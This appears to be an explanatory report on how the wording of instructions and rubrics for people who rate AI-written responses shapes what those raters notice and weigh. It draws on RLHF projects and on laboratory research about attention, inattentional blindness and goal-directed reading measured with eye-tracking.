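# How instructions and rubrics shape what human raters notice in AI-written text

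## What are raters asked to do, and what would it mean for wording to change what they notice?

Companies and researchers who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. This report calls these people raters, though they are also known as annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. A rater works from an instruction, the text that sets out the task and includes the question to answer. Often the rater also has a rubric, a list of qualities by which to judge a response, sometimes with a description of what a low or high score looks like. Each quality on the list, such as accuracy or clarity, is called a criterion.

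The wording of these documents varies a great deal between projects and probably affects the verdicts, but it is harder to establish how. Suppose one rater is asked "which response is more accurate?" and another is asked "which response is more helpful?", and they pick different winners. Perhaps the first rater saw an error that the second missed, or perhaps both saw it and only the first thought it mattered. We can't tell which from their verdicts alone.

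### Who rates, and where the judgments go

Developers use ratings to evaluate models and to help train them. In evaluation, they count how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's. Lambert explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training needs people because nobody can write a formula for what users want from a response, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

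Raters' choices reach the language model by way of a reward model, a second program that developers train to predict those choices and that then scores new responses in the raters' place. Developers adjust the language model until its responses earn high scores. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. Their raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine responses yield 36). For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the reward model gives the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), and training reduces the quantity

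−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The σ term is the predicted probability that a rater prefers y₁. It is 50% when the two responses have equal scores and about 73% when y₁ scores one point higher. Training raises the score of the response the rater chose relative to the other. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so the reward model receives the same ranked pair whether she noticed an error and forgave it or missed it.

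Some projects record more than which response a rater chose, then discard much of the extra information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recorded how strongly raters preferred one response over another from an early Anthropic assistant. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

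The workforce has grown since then. Bai and colleagues relied on about 30 "select" workers and a wider pool from a crowdsourcing site, and Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report using more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from NVIDIA, with separate pools for science, programming and languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and programming raters needed work experience as software engineers. According to Lambert, a developer who buys such data usually first agrees with the vendor on the instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. Researchers can settle hard cases with 30 raters in a chat channel, as Bai and colleagues did, but thousands of raters probably have to rely more on the written instructions.

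Written criteria are now also used more directly in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which language models judge responses against checklist-style rubrics to produce the reward signal, and *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes how a language model can write the rubrics too. Human attention still matters wherever people apply the rubric or produce the preferences, though not where a model does the reading.

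Rating tasks take a few standard forms. In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The raters in Wang and colleagues' project chose among six degrees of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters can also give one overall judgment (a holistic rating) or judge each criterion separately (an analytic rating), and many projects use both. In *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, raters ordered some responses from best to worst, considering correctness and helpfulness, and scored others from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. Ouyang and colleagues' raters gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, including whether it made things up.

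### What researchers tell raters

Instructions range from a single question to a manual. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better or mark them as equally good. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for language models' advice, has an annotation manual that begins with an instruction to read the whole document before scoring anything. Its lay raters received scale descriptions, worked examples and a comprehension check derived from the manual.

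The older projects show that a word or a ranking of priorities can matter a great deal. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. On the main task, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. On a parallel task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and observed that raters often preferred responses with broken links.

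Raters saw short instructions in a pop-up window, with a link to a longer page. That page included a direct request to check specific factual claims and a warning to be very suspicious of any web link, because the assistant had no internet access and often made links up. Two raters on the same project could therefore be working from rather different instructions, depending on whether they had opened the longer page.

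Ouyang and colleagues told raters producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed this: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." Raters were still to favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The researchers had earlier asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful". They dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text, and asked about narrower things instead, such as whether a response contained violent content.

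Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Feelings to Metrics* by leaving accuracy out of the comparison. They examined "vibe-testing", in which people judge a model by trying it on their own tasks and seeing how well its responses suit them. They automated this practice for programming problems and compared the automatic verdicts with those of six graduate students. Each student read pairs of responses from the viewpoint of a described user, either a novice who values detailed explanation or an experienced developer who wants concise, technical answers. The student marked a winner or a tie on each of seven dimensions, including clarity, tone and cognitive load, and gave an overall preference.

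The researchers asked the students to choose the response that better served the user described, and told them explicitly that correctness was not the criterion. This made sense because the automated procedure checked correctness separately by running the benchmark's own tests. But a rater who follows that instruction has little reason to look for bugs, and she should not base her choice solely on a bug she happens to see.

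Other current instructions steer raters by what they list and in what order. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), raters score quality from 1 to 5 based on fluency, relevance and substance, "in order of importance". Factual accuracy is not a separate factor, whereas in *PLLuM* it was part of the first criterion. Wang and colleagues asked programming raters to consider whether code had enough comments, and multilingual raters to penalise responses in the wrong language. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked raters to focus on the "substance" of responses, which presumably meant paying less attention to style.

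### Four links between the text and the label

Suppose a user asks how leap years work. Response A is polished, with short headings, a friendly analogy and a neat closing line, but its third paragraph incorrectly states that every year divisible by four is a leap year, including 1900. Response B correctly explains in three plain sentences that years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years, which must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. This example is invented, but Bai and colleagues describe a similar test item, in which a fluent account of American presidential elections contains subtle inaccuracies and the alternative is a plain admission of ignorance.

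The rater has to look at the third paragraph of A before the error there can affect her verdict, and she may never do so. Several of the students who rated for Itzhak and colleagues said that they sometimes skimmed parts of long responses and relied on rules of thumb. An instruction could change where raters look by requiring them to read both responses to the end, or by asking for an accuracy score that sends them back to the text.

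The next link is noticing, which means registering a feature well enough to report it or act on it. A rater's eyes can pass over "1900" without her noticing it. An instruction might alert her to factual claims; the longer page that Bai and colleagues provided included an example response with made-up statistics. But however alert she is, a rater who has never heard of the century rule can't check A's claim against it, and she may have no reason to doubt the claim unless she sees that B contradicts it. Merely mentioning accuracy in the instructions does not give her the missing knowledge, but asking her to look things up might. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the web for this purpose.

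Once the rater has noticed the error, she has to weight it, or decide how much it counts. One rater may treat the mistake as fatal because the rule is exactly what the user wanted to know. Another may see it as a small slip in the much better of two explanations. The trade-off rules in Ouyang and colleagues' instructions affect this step most directly, since a rater can apply them only to faults she has already found. Telling raters that correctness is not the criterion can reduce the error's weight to zero without changing whether they notice it, though it may well make them less likely to notice it too.

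The last link turns the rater's judgment into a label in the dataset, and the same judgment can be recorded differently depending on the study. Suppose a rater thinks A and B are about equal. The form used in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* lets her record exactly that. On Wang and colleagues' scale, she has to lean one way or declare neither response valid. Bai and colleagues told raters in this position to choose a button near the middle, and the weakest preferences never reached the training data.

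Four raters could thus all choose A for different reasons. One stopped reading after the second paragraph, one read the false sentence without noticing the error, one noticed it but decided it didn't matter enough to choose B, and one thought the responses were equal but had no way to say so. A developer who wants to stop rewarding such errors would need a different remedy for each rater. A reminder that accuracy comes first might change the third rater's choice without helping the second notice the error.

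In practice, the links do not always occur in order. A rater who notices one false claim may go back and read everything else more suspiciously, and a rater who has already settled on A may stop looking. A change in labels alone does not show which link changed. To separate noticing from weighting, researchers need either more evidence about the rater or a numerical model of how she makes her choices.

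### What counts as a change of wording

An experimenter can change only the question, for example from "Which response is better?" to "Which response is more accurate?" or, as in the parallel task of Bai and colleagues, from "more helpful" to "more harmful". This changes what raters are supposed to weigh, so their new answers are weak evidence of what they noticed. If raters switch from A to B when the question is about accuracy, some of them may already have known about 1900 when they chose A.

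The experimenter could instead keep the question "which response is better?" and change the criteria listed beneath it. If accuracy is added to a list of clarity and tone, a rater might start searching for false claims, or she might only start counting those she would have noticed anyway. Raters might also pay less attention to qualities missing from the list than they would with no list.

Finally, the order or format of the rubric can change while the question and criteria stay the same. Accuracy can move from the bottom of the list to the top, or raters can score each criterion separately instead of making a single overall choice. With separate scores, a rater has to score accuracy even if she has noticed nothing about it. If she gives Response A a 5 out of 5, she may have checked its claims and wrongly judged them correct, or she may have noticed no problems without checking.

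Real instructions seldom differ in only one of these respects. Ouyang and colleagues kept the same three main criteria when they reversed the priorities, but they also revised the wording and the list of yes/no questions during the project. The students in the vibe-testing study answered a different question from Bai and colleagues' raters, used different criteria and a different form, and were reading code. Comparing such projects shows how much instructions vary, but finding out what effect the variation has requires giving comparable raters the same responses and changing one thing at a time.

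That leaves three questions. Does the wording of an instruction or rubric change what raters notice in a response, apart from how they weigh it and what label they give? How can anyone measure noticing when raters usually record only a choice or a score? And do laboratory findings about instructed attention, which come largely from simpler material and tightly controlled tasks, hold for long, open-ended writing?

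## What do laboratory studies of perception show about instructed attention?

Psychologists have long given people a task in words and then recorded what they looked at or noticed. They have mostly used pictures and short films, where the researcher knows exactly what was shown. The oldest experiments measured only where people looked.

### Seven viewings of one painting

The Soviet researcher Alfred Yarbus recorded a person's eye movements while she looked at the same painting for different purposes. The painting, by Ilya Repin, shows a revolutionary coming home unexpectedly after a long imprisonment. A tiny mirror on the viewer's eye reflected a beam of light onto photosensitive paper, leaving a trace of her gaze. Psychologists usually cite Yarbus (1967), *Eye Movements During Perception of Complex Objects*, but Luria, Karpov and Yarbuss (1966), *Disturbances of active visual perception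 with lesions of the frontal lobes*, also describe the procedure.

The viewer first looked at the picture freely for three minutes. Before each of six further viewings, she heard a different question. The questions were about whether the family was rich or poor, how old the people were, what everybody had been doing before the man came in, the clothes, the furniture, and how long the man had been away.

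The traces differed greatly from one question to the next. Kardan (2015) recounts that the viewer concentrated on the faces when asked about ages, and looked more widely over the objects in the room when asked about the family's material circumstances. Neither question mentioned faces or objects, so she had to work out for herself where the answer was likely to be.

Yarbus's evidence is thin because he had only one viewer, and she saw the same picture seven times. She had spent fifteen minutes looking at the room by the time she heard the question about furniture, so familiarity or boredom could account for some of the changes. But later studies with more people found the same main result. *The Changing Landscape* (2019), a review of research on how people look at scenes, reports that Castelhano and colleagues found that the task affected where people fixated but not how long each fixation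 lasted. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (2026) repeats the seven tasks and describes two earlier repetitions, one with 17 observers and one that used webcams and got usable data from 26 people.

Luria and his co-authors instead wanted to find out how damage to the brain's frontal lobes affects viewing. They showed the painting to a 54-year-old railway worker with a tumour in his right frontal lobe. He could follow a moving spot with his eyes, and he gave sensible answers to the questions. When asked what the family had been doing earlier, he said they had been doing farm work and mentioned a cow and some chickens. Yet his gaze wandered in much the same disorganised way whatever the question. He is a single patient, but his case suggests that understanding a question is not enough to make someone search a picture for the answer. It also shows that someone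 can give a plausible answer without having searched.

### Guessing the question from the eye movements

Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012), in *Reconsidering Yarbus*, tried and failed to infer observers' tasks from their eye movements, which should be possible if the question shapes the gaze as strongly as Yarbus's traces suggest. Their observers looked at photographs for ten seconds each while carrying out one of four tasks. The researchers then gave features of each recording, such as the number of fixations and their average length, to a pattern classifier, a program that learns to sort records into categories.

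The classifier identified which photograph a person had been looking at, and which person it was, more often than chance, but it couldn't identify the task the person had been given. Extending the viewing time to a minute made little difference, and human judges who studied the traces also failed to identify the task.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, analysed the same data with a different kind of classifier and identified the task 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They then ran a larger version of the original experiment, in which 21 observers viewed 15 scenes, including Repin's, under Yarbus's seven instructions. The classifier identified the task 24% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, had also successfully classified people's tasks from their gaze.

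So gaze contains some information about the question, but Borji and Itti's classifier got about three-quarters of the cases wrong in the larger experiment. These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a question can shift where people look on average and still be hard to recover from one recording. The picture and the viewer's own habits also have a large influence. Some of the features may also have been poor clues, such as average fixation length, which Castelhano and colleagues found didn't vary with the task.

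### Counting passes and missing a gorilla

Researchers study what people notice, rather than where they look, by giving them a task, putting an unexpected object in view and asking afterwards whether they saw it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice such an object while attention is on something else.

In *Gorillas in our midst*, the most famous of these experiments, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second film of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. They told each person to watch one team and either count all its passes or keep separate counts of its bounce passes and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, taking five seconds to cross. For some versions, the researchers filmed the players and the woman together. For others, they superimposed separate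 films, which made everyone look partly transparent.

Of the 192 people whose data the researchers kept, 46% failed to report the intruder. Among those with the harder counting task, 45% noticed her, compared with 64% of those with the easier one. An instruction can therefore reduce noticing simply by giving people more to do. Simons and Chabris also describe an earlier experiment by Neisser and Dube, in which only 6 of 28 people following a game noticed a woman with an umbrella, whereas people who just watched the screen always saw her.

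The instruction about which team to watch affected how many people noticed the gorilla. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of people told to watch the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those told to watch the white team. Both groups saw the same films and answered the same questions afterwards. Nobody had to decide whether the gorilla mattered, so differences in how much weight people gave it can't explain the gap.

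The umbrella woman wore pale clothes that matched neither team, and overall the choice of team made little difference to how many people noticed her (62% of those watching the black team and 69% of those watching the white). The average conceals a less tidy pattern, though. Combining the easy and hard tasks from Simons and Chabris's results leaves 24 people in each group:

| Intruder and type of film | Noticed while watching white team | Noticed while watching black team |
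|---|---:|---:|
| Gorilla, superimposed film | 8% | 46% |
| Gorilla, ordinary film | 46% | 71% |
| Umbrella woman, superimposed film | 46% | 67% |
| Umbrella woman, ordinary film | 92% | 58% |

The gorilla result goes in the same direction in both types of film, but the umbrella result reverses. The groups were small, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. People who noticed the intruder had counted only slightly less accurately than the rest, so poor counting doesn't seem to explain who noticed.

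### How an instruction prepares people to notice

The usual explanation of the gorilla result is that an instruction gives people an attentional set, a readiness to notice certain features. Viewers counting the black team's passes have to separate dark shirts from light ones, so they are more likely to notice anything else dark, even though nobody told them to look for it. Viewers counting the white team's passes have to ignore dark figures, and the gorilla is dark too. Simons and Chabris point out that their data can't show whether the gorilla's resemblance to the attended team matters more than its difference from the ignored one.

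Most, Scholl and colleagues (2005) investigated this with simpler displays in *What You See Is What You Set*. Observers followed one group of moving shapes on a screen and ignored another, until an unexpected shape crossed the display. Some properties of the unexpected shape affected how often people noticed it, but the researchers concluded that the observers' attentional set had the greatest influence. Kreitz (2015), in *The influence of attention set working memory capacity and expectations*, reports that people also notice an unexpected object more often when it is close in meaning to what they are attending to.

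People seem to notice some meaningful stimuli whatever their task. In experiments by Mack and Rock, which Simons and Chabris summarise, people usually noticed their own name when it appeared without warning, but tended to miss it if one letter was different.

People do not always attend to the feature that the instruction names. In one later experiment, researchers showed people four black squares and four white diamonds and told them to count how often either the squares or the diamonds bounced. The instruction mentioned only shape, but people tracked colour because black and white were easier to tell apart than squares and diamonds. When an unexpected white square appeared, nobody counting the black squares reported it, but two-thirds of those counting the white diamonds did.

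Warning viewers about one surprise does not necessarily help them notice another. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes making a sequel to the basketball film in 2010 for viewers who already expected a gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events.

### Looking straight at something and missing it

People can miss an unexpected object even when it appears exactly where they are looking. Mack and Rock asked people to judge which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and then added an unexpected object. When people were looking at the cross and the object was a little to one side, about 25% missed the object. When the cross was to one side and the object appeared where they were looking, about 75% missed it, because their attention had moved to the cross while their eyes stayed still.

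The same thing can happen to experts doing familiar work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes five papers on radiologists or other observers who searched medical images containing something unexpected. In the best known, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye-tracking showed that twelve of those twenty had looked directly at its location.

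A fixation on the gorilla was therefore poor evidence that a radiologist had noticed it. We can learn less from the experiment about the effect of the instruction, because all the radiologists had the same task. Missing a gorilla on a scan is harmless in itself, but other experiments in the review used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

### Blindness or reluctance to report?

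Almost all the evidence on inattentional blindness depends on asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. People who did see something might still say no because they were unsure what it was, doubted that it counted as unusual, or worried that mentioning it would suggest they hadn't been concentrating on the task.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 people that tested this possibility. The first was based on Mack and Rock's cross. After three ordinary trials, a red line appeared to the left or right at the same time as the cross, for a fifth of a second. When the researchers asked whether there had been anything unusual, 28.6% of people said no. The researchers then told participants that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of the people who had denied noticing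 anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. This is roughly the result we would expect if a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed, but it is also consistent with most of them having a faint impression of the line.

In another experiment, people who denied noticing a line could name its colour more often than chance. The researchers also asked some people whether they had noticed anything when no line had appeared, to find out how ready people were to say yes. People leaned towards saying no. Lack of confidence didn't fully explain the denials, because even those who were confident they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

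Nartker and colleagues think this challenges the view that people who miss an unexpected object have no awareness of it. Inattention might weaken the experience without eliminating it. Their data don't settle the question, since information that never reached awareness could also have improved people's guesses. The data also pool one answer from each of many people, so they can't show how much any one person saw. The researchers' earlier paper, *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (2023), argues that "looking but failing to see" covers six kinds of failure, which call for different experiments.

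People who answer "no" may also have noticed something and then forgotten it, though there is evidence against this. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment by Becklen and Cervone in which some people answered questions as soon as the umbrella woman had left the screen and others answered after the film ended. About a third of each group noticed her. When the film stopped while she was halfway across the screen, only 7% did.

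Nartker and colleagues still describe inattentional blindness as extremely robust. Their results undermine the assumption that everyone who says no saw nothing, so the 46% who failed to report the intruder in the basketball film probably include some people who had a vague impression of her. Reluctance alone could explain the difference between the two groups of viewers only if those watching the white team saw the gorilla just as clearly as those watching the black team but kept quiet about it more often. Simons and Chabris asked up to four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the person had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Only one person in the whole experiment said no to the first question and then reported the intruder in answer to a later one. The instruction more likely affected how well people saw the gorilla, even if some of those who missed it glimpsed something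 dark.

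## Does a reader's goal change what is read closely and remembered?

The people in those experiments looked at films, shapes or scans, whereas raters read text. People generally read text in order, so a goal can't lead them to the relevant part as easily as Yarbus's question about ages led viewers to look at the faces. But a goal might still affect how long they spend on a sentence, whether they reread it and what they remember. Psychologists have studied this mainly by giving people the same text and different reasons for reading it.

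### A house seen by a burglar and a home buyer

In *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) used a story they wrote about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's home. Some details would matter to a burglar: a side door that is always open, a coin collection and a colour television. Others would matter to someone thinking of buying the house: new stone siding, a damp basement and a leak in a bedroom ceiling.

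The researchers divided the story into 72 details and asked students to rate the importance of each. Some students read as burglars, some as home buyers and some with no assigned role. The burglars' and home buyers' rankings correlated at only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Students with the same instructions agreed closely, so the role strongly affected how important they considered each detail.

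Other students then read the story for two minutes, spent twelve minutes on a vocabulary test and wrote down everything they could remember. Another group did the same with a story about a remote island, which some read as a florist and others as a castaway. Across both stories, readers recalled 48% of the details that were most important from their assigned point of view and 25% of the least important. A week later, they remembered 68% of the important details they had first recalled, compared with 53% of the unimportant ones.

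The home-buyer role worked less well than the others. Importance ratings from readers given the burglar role predicted which details other "burglars" recalled (a correlation of 0.57), but the home buyers' ratings hardly predicted what home buyers recalled (0.16). Home buyers also reported keeping their role in mind less of the time. Pichert and Anderson suggest that students know about burglars from novels and television, while few know much about buying a house. A rater told to read as a doctor or a software engineer might likewise have trouble if she doesn't know what such a person looks for.

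### Details that came back

A reader asked to take a burglar's perspective may not recall the damp basement because she didn't notice it while reading, or because she noticed it but didn't think of it when recalling the story as a burglar. In *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, Anderson and Pichert (1977) separated these possibilities by changing readers' roles after they had finished reading.

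Thirty-nine students read the house story as a burglar or a home buyer and wrote down what they remembered. After five minutes on another task, they recalled the story again without rereading it, half in the same role and half in the other. The table shows how many they recalled of the 15 details that mattered mostly to burglars and the 13 that mattered mostly to home buyers.

| Role while reading | Role at second recall | Burglar details, first and second recall | Home-buyer details, first and second recall |
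|---|---|---:|---:|
| Burglar | Burglar | 68%, 69% | 39%, 35% |
| Home buyer | Home buyer | 70%, 68% | 58%, 58% |
| Home buyer | Burglar | 54%, 64% | 58%, 56% |
| Burglar | Home buyer | 73%, 61% | 37%, 42% |

On average, students who changed roles recalled 7.1 percentage points more of the details that had just become relevant. Students who kept their role recalled 2.9 points less of the details that were still irrelevant to them. Nobody had reread the story, so the extra details must already have been in memory. Anderson and Pichert point out that guessing is an unlikely explanation, because few people would guess that the mother was never home on Thursdays.

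The students had therefore taken in some information that they didn't report, even though the researchers had stressed that they should write down everything they could remember. But the gain was only about one detail per person. The table also shows that home buyers recalled over half of the burglar details on their first attempt, so having a role didn't stop people from taking in other details.

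Anderson and Pichert repeated the experiment with 16 students, all of whom changed roles, and interviewed them afterwards. Nine of the twelve who answered insisted they had written down everything they could the first time. One student remembered the basement only after switching to the home buyer role and mentally searching the rooms for faults. Another had deliberately left out the jewels because they wouldn't be sold with the house.

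These findings affect how to interpret raters' explanations of their choices. A rater asked about tone may not mention a wrong date, even if she would have remembered it when asked about accuracy, so leaving it out is weak evidence that she missed it.

The same interviews suggest that the role affected the reading itself. All twelve students who gave a clear answer about this said they directed their attention to what mattered in their role. Baillet and Keenan (1986) provide better evidence in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, where they varied the delay before people switched perspective. People who switched immediately recalled more of what was relevant to the new perspective, as in the original experiment. Those who switched after a week continued to recall more of what had been relevant while they were reading. Other researchers haven't always found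 that a new perspective helps people recall new facts, even without such a long delay. A person's goal while reading seems to have a more lasting effect than one adopted afterward, perhaps because she reads the relevant parts more closely.

### Where the extra time goes

Goetz, Schallert and colleagues (1982), in *Reading in Perspective*, tested this by timing people as they read. They expanded the house story to 66 sentences and showed it on a computer one sentence at a time, with the reader pressing a key to continue. If a role makes people pay extra attention to relevant sentences, they should spend longer on those sentences. But a reader in the burglar role already expects to hear about valuables, so she might take in a sentence about jewels without extra effort, or even faster than usual.

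Readers in both roles spent longer on the sentences relevant to them, though the difference was statistically significant only for the home buyers. Readers in the burglar role recalled significantly more burglar information, but the home buyers' advantage in recalling home-buying information was not significant. Longer reading therefore did not consistently go with better recall, and Goetz and colleagues warn that the extra time may not have caused the improvement in memory.

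To test whether people's own occupations would act like an assigned role, they also recruited police officers, real-estate students and education students. The police spent slightly longer on the burglar sentences than on the home-buyer ones (255 versus 245 milliseconds per syllable), and the education students did the opposite. But occupation had no clear effect on which kind of information people recalled. When people from different occupations had the same assigned role, their importance ratings correlated at between 0.75 and 0.96. A brief instruction seems to have mattered more than occupation, although the real-estate students were only taking an introductory course and may not have had much expertise.

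Eye-tracking studies have since confirmed that people spend longer reading information relevant to their goal. In *Perspective effects on online text processing* (Kaakinen, Hyönä and Keenan, 2002), people read about four countries to decide whether a particular one would be a good place to live. They fixated for longer on information about that country and remembered it better. In *Perspective effects on expository text comprehension* (Kaakinen and Hyönä, 2005), 36 people read about four rare illnesses with one perspective in mind and thought aloud after certain sentences. Their comments indicated that they used the extra time to rehearse the relevant facts.

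A later experiment measured how 60 Finnish students read individual words. Some students read about rare diseases, imagining that a friend had been diagnosed with one and that they would have to explain it to others. The rest read about familiar illnesses, imagining that they would have to teach schoolchildren about flu or diarrhoea. Before moving on, students spent longer on each word in sentences relevant to their task than in other sentences. The difference was 22 milliseconds at the beginning of a sentence and 52 at the end, where readers often pause to put its meaning together. They also looked back at earlier words more often when reading relevant sentences.

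The students read the text twice with one illness in mind, then a third time with another. At the ends of sentences that had just become relevant, they spent about 50 milliseconds longer on each word than they had on the second reading. This suggests that two readings had left them with only a sketchy memory of those sentences. Anderson and Pichert's students had kept some details irrelevant to their role, but people apparently take in such details less thoroughly than relevant ones.

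### What readers already know

Prior knowledge affects how selectively people can read. In the Finnish experiment, students reading about familiar illnesses skipped 30% of the words in irrelevant sentences and 22% in relevant ones. Students reading about rare diseases skipped 17% and 15%, and the gap between those two figures could have been chance. This second group may have had to read more of a sentence before they could tell whether it was relevant.

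Knowledge can also make relevant information quicker to absorb. In an earlier experiment with the same texts, people reading about familiar illnesses spent much less extra time on the relevant sentences than people reading about rare diseases did, but they still remembered those sentences better than the irrelevant ones. In *Perspective-driven text comprehension* (2008), Kaakinen and Hyönä asked 64 people to read a story as a burglar or an interior designer. The readers shared more knowledge of what interests burglars than of what interests interior designers, and this again influenced how the assigned perspective affected their reading. They also remembered relevant information better when the story made its relevance explicit.

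Reading time is therefore an uncertain guide to how well someone has assessed a claim. A rater who knows the century rule might spot the error about 1900 at a glance, while one who doesn't might spend a long time on the sentence and still miss it.

### Reading for errors

Proofreading resembles checking accuracy more than reading as a burglar does, because a proofreader has to look for faults that could be anywhere. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Hadar and Berzak, 2024) cites experiments, including those by Kaakinen and Hyönä (2010) and Schotter and colleagues (2014), which found that eye movements in special tasks such as proofreading differ from those in ordinary reading. Schotter and colleagues also found that how proofreaders process words depends on the type of error they are looking for.

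This makes sense because different errors call for different checks. A reader can spot "teh" without considering the rest of the sentence, but she has to work out what the sentence should mean to spot the mistake in "a letter form my aunt." So an instruction to look for errors could affect people's reading in different ways, depending on which errors they have in mind. Neither check would catch the false claim about 1900, because every word in it is spelled correctly and makes sense in its sentence.

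### Recovering a reader's question from her gaze

Yevgeni Berzak's group at the Technion has tried to infer readers' goals from their eye movements, as others have done with people looking at pictures. The group used OneStop, a public dataset of eye-movement recordings from 360 adults reading Guardian articles one paragraph at a time. Half of the participants saw a question about each paragraph before reading it, so they knew what to look for, and the other half saw the question only afterwards. Everyone then chose an answer on the next screen and could not return to the paragraph.

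Earlier analyses showed that people with a question in advance read faster on average, and that their eye movements differed before, within and after the passage needed to answer it. Shubi and colleagues tested whether a program could use a single eye-movement recording to identify whether the reader had a question in advance. They trained several programs on the recordings. Some programs also received the text of the paragraph, but none received the question.

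The best individual program was right 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Total reading time alone gave 59%, and programs that used eye movements without the text reached 67% at most. The best program was still right 88% of the time when both the reader and the paragraph were new to it, so it wasn't just recognising particular people. It was right 78% of the time using only the first 5% of fixations, which is about a second and a half of reading in paragraphs that took 24 seconds on average. This suggests that having a question changes how people read from the start, not just when they reach the answer.

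Borji and Itti's classifier did far worse with photographs, but Shubi and colleagues' program had an easier task in some respects. It had to distinguish only two ways of reading, and it could use the text as well as the reader's gaze. It could not identify which question the reader had in mind.

Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, took on that harder problem. They had three questions for each paragraph and trained programs to pick the one that the reader had seen. One of their simpler methods starts by representing each word as a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. The program then calculates an average for the paragraph, giving more weight to words on which the reader spent longer:

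p = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers for word i, and tᵢ is the fraction of the total reading time spent on that word. The program represents each question in the same way and picks the one most similar to p. If someone lingers over words about money, for example, the program is more likely to pick a question about money.

Two of the three questions about each paragraph required information from the same passage. A program can't tell those two apart just by finding where the reader slowed down, so it has to rely on subtler differences within the passage. Hadar and colleagues report considerable success in picking the right question from several, and some progress with the harder task of reconstructing its wording.

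### How far this is from rating

Readers in these studies didn't have to judge the quality of a text or compare it with another. Their goals mostly concerned its content, and the researchers could usually identify the relevant part, such as the leaking ceiling, the sentences about typhus or the passage that answered a question. A rater judging accuracy doesn't know in advance which sentence might be false. Clarity and tone are even harder to locate, since they may depend on the whole response.

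The reading conditions also differed from a rater's. The OneStop paragraphs averaged 109 words, and participants had one question and could not return to the paragraph after moving on. A rater may have two much longer responses side by side and several criteria to remember, and can reread either response after reading the other.

These experiments are most useful for predicting the effect of specific instructions. Raters told to check how a response explains century years will probably read the paragraph about 1900 more closely and remember it better. It is much less clear where they would slow down if they were asked only which response was more accurate.

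## How can raters' reading be followed while they compare responses?

Researchers can record which words a rater reads and for how long, either by filming the rater's eyes or by having the rater uncover the text with a mouse. Two studies from 2025 did this while people compared pairs of responses. Such recordings show where raters looked in much more detail than a choice or a score can. They show what raters noticed only to the extent that people pay attention to the words they are looking at.

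### From a camera image to reading times

A reader's eyes move along a line of text in jumps of about seven to nine letters. The pause between jumps, called a fixation, usually lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, explain that people take in almost nothing during a jump and see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Readers therefore have to keep moving their eyes to bring new words into focus.

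Most eye trackers in reading research shine infrared light on the eye and film the pupil, often along with the light's reflection from the front of the eye. Before the experiment, the software is calibrated: the reader looks at dots in known places so that it can match each camera image to a part of the screen. The reader then looks at more dots so that the researcher can measure the error. Ideally, the error should be less than the width of one letter, since only a space separates neighbouring English words.

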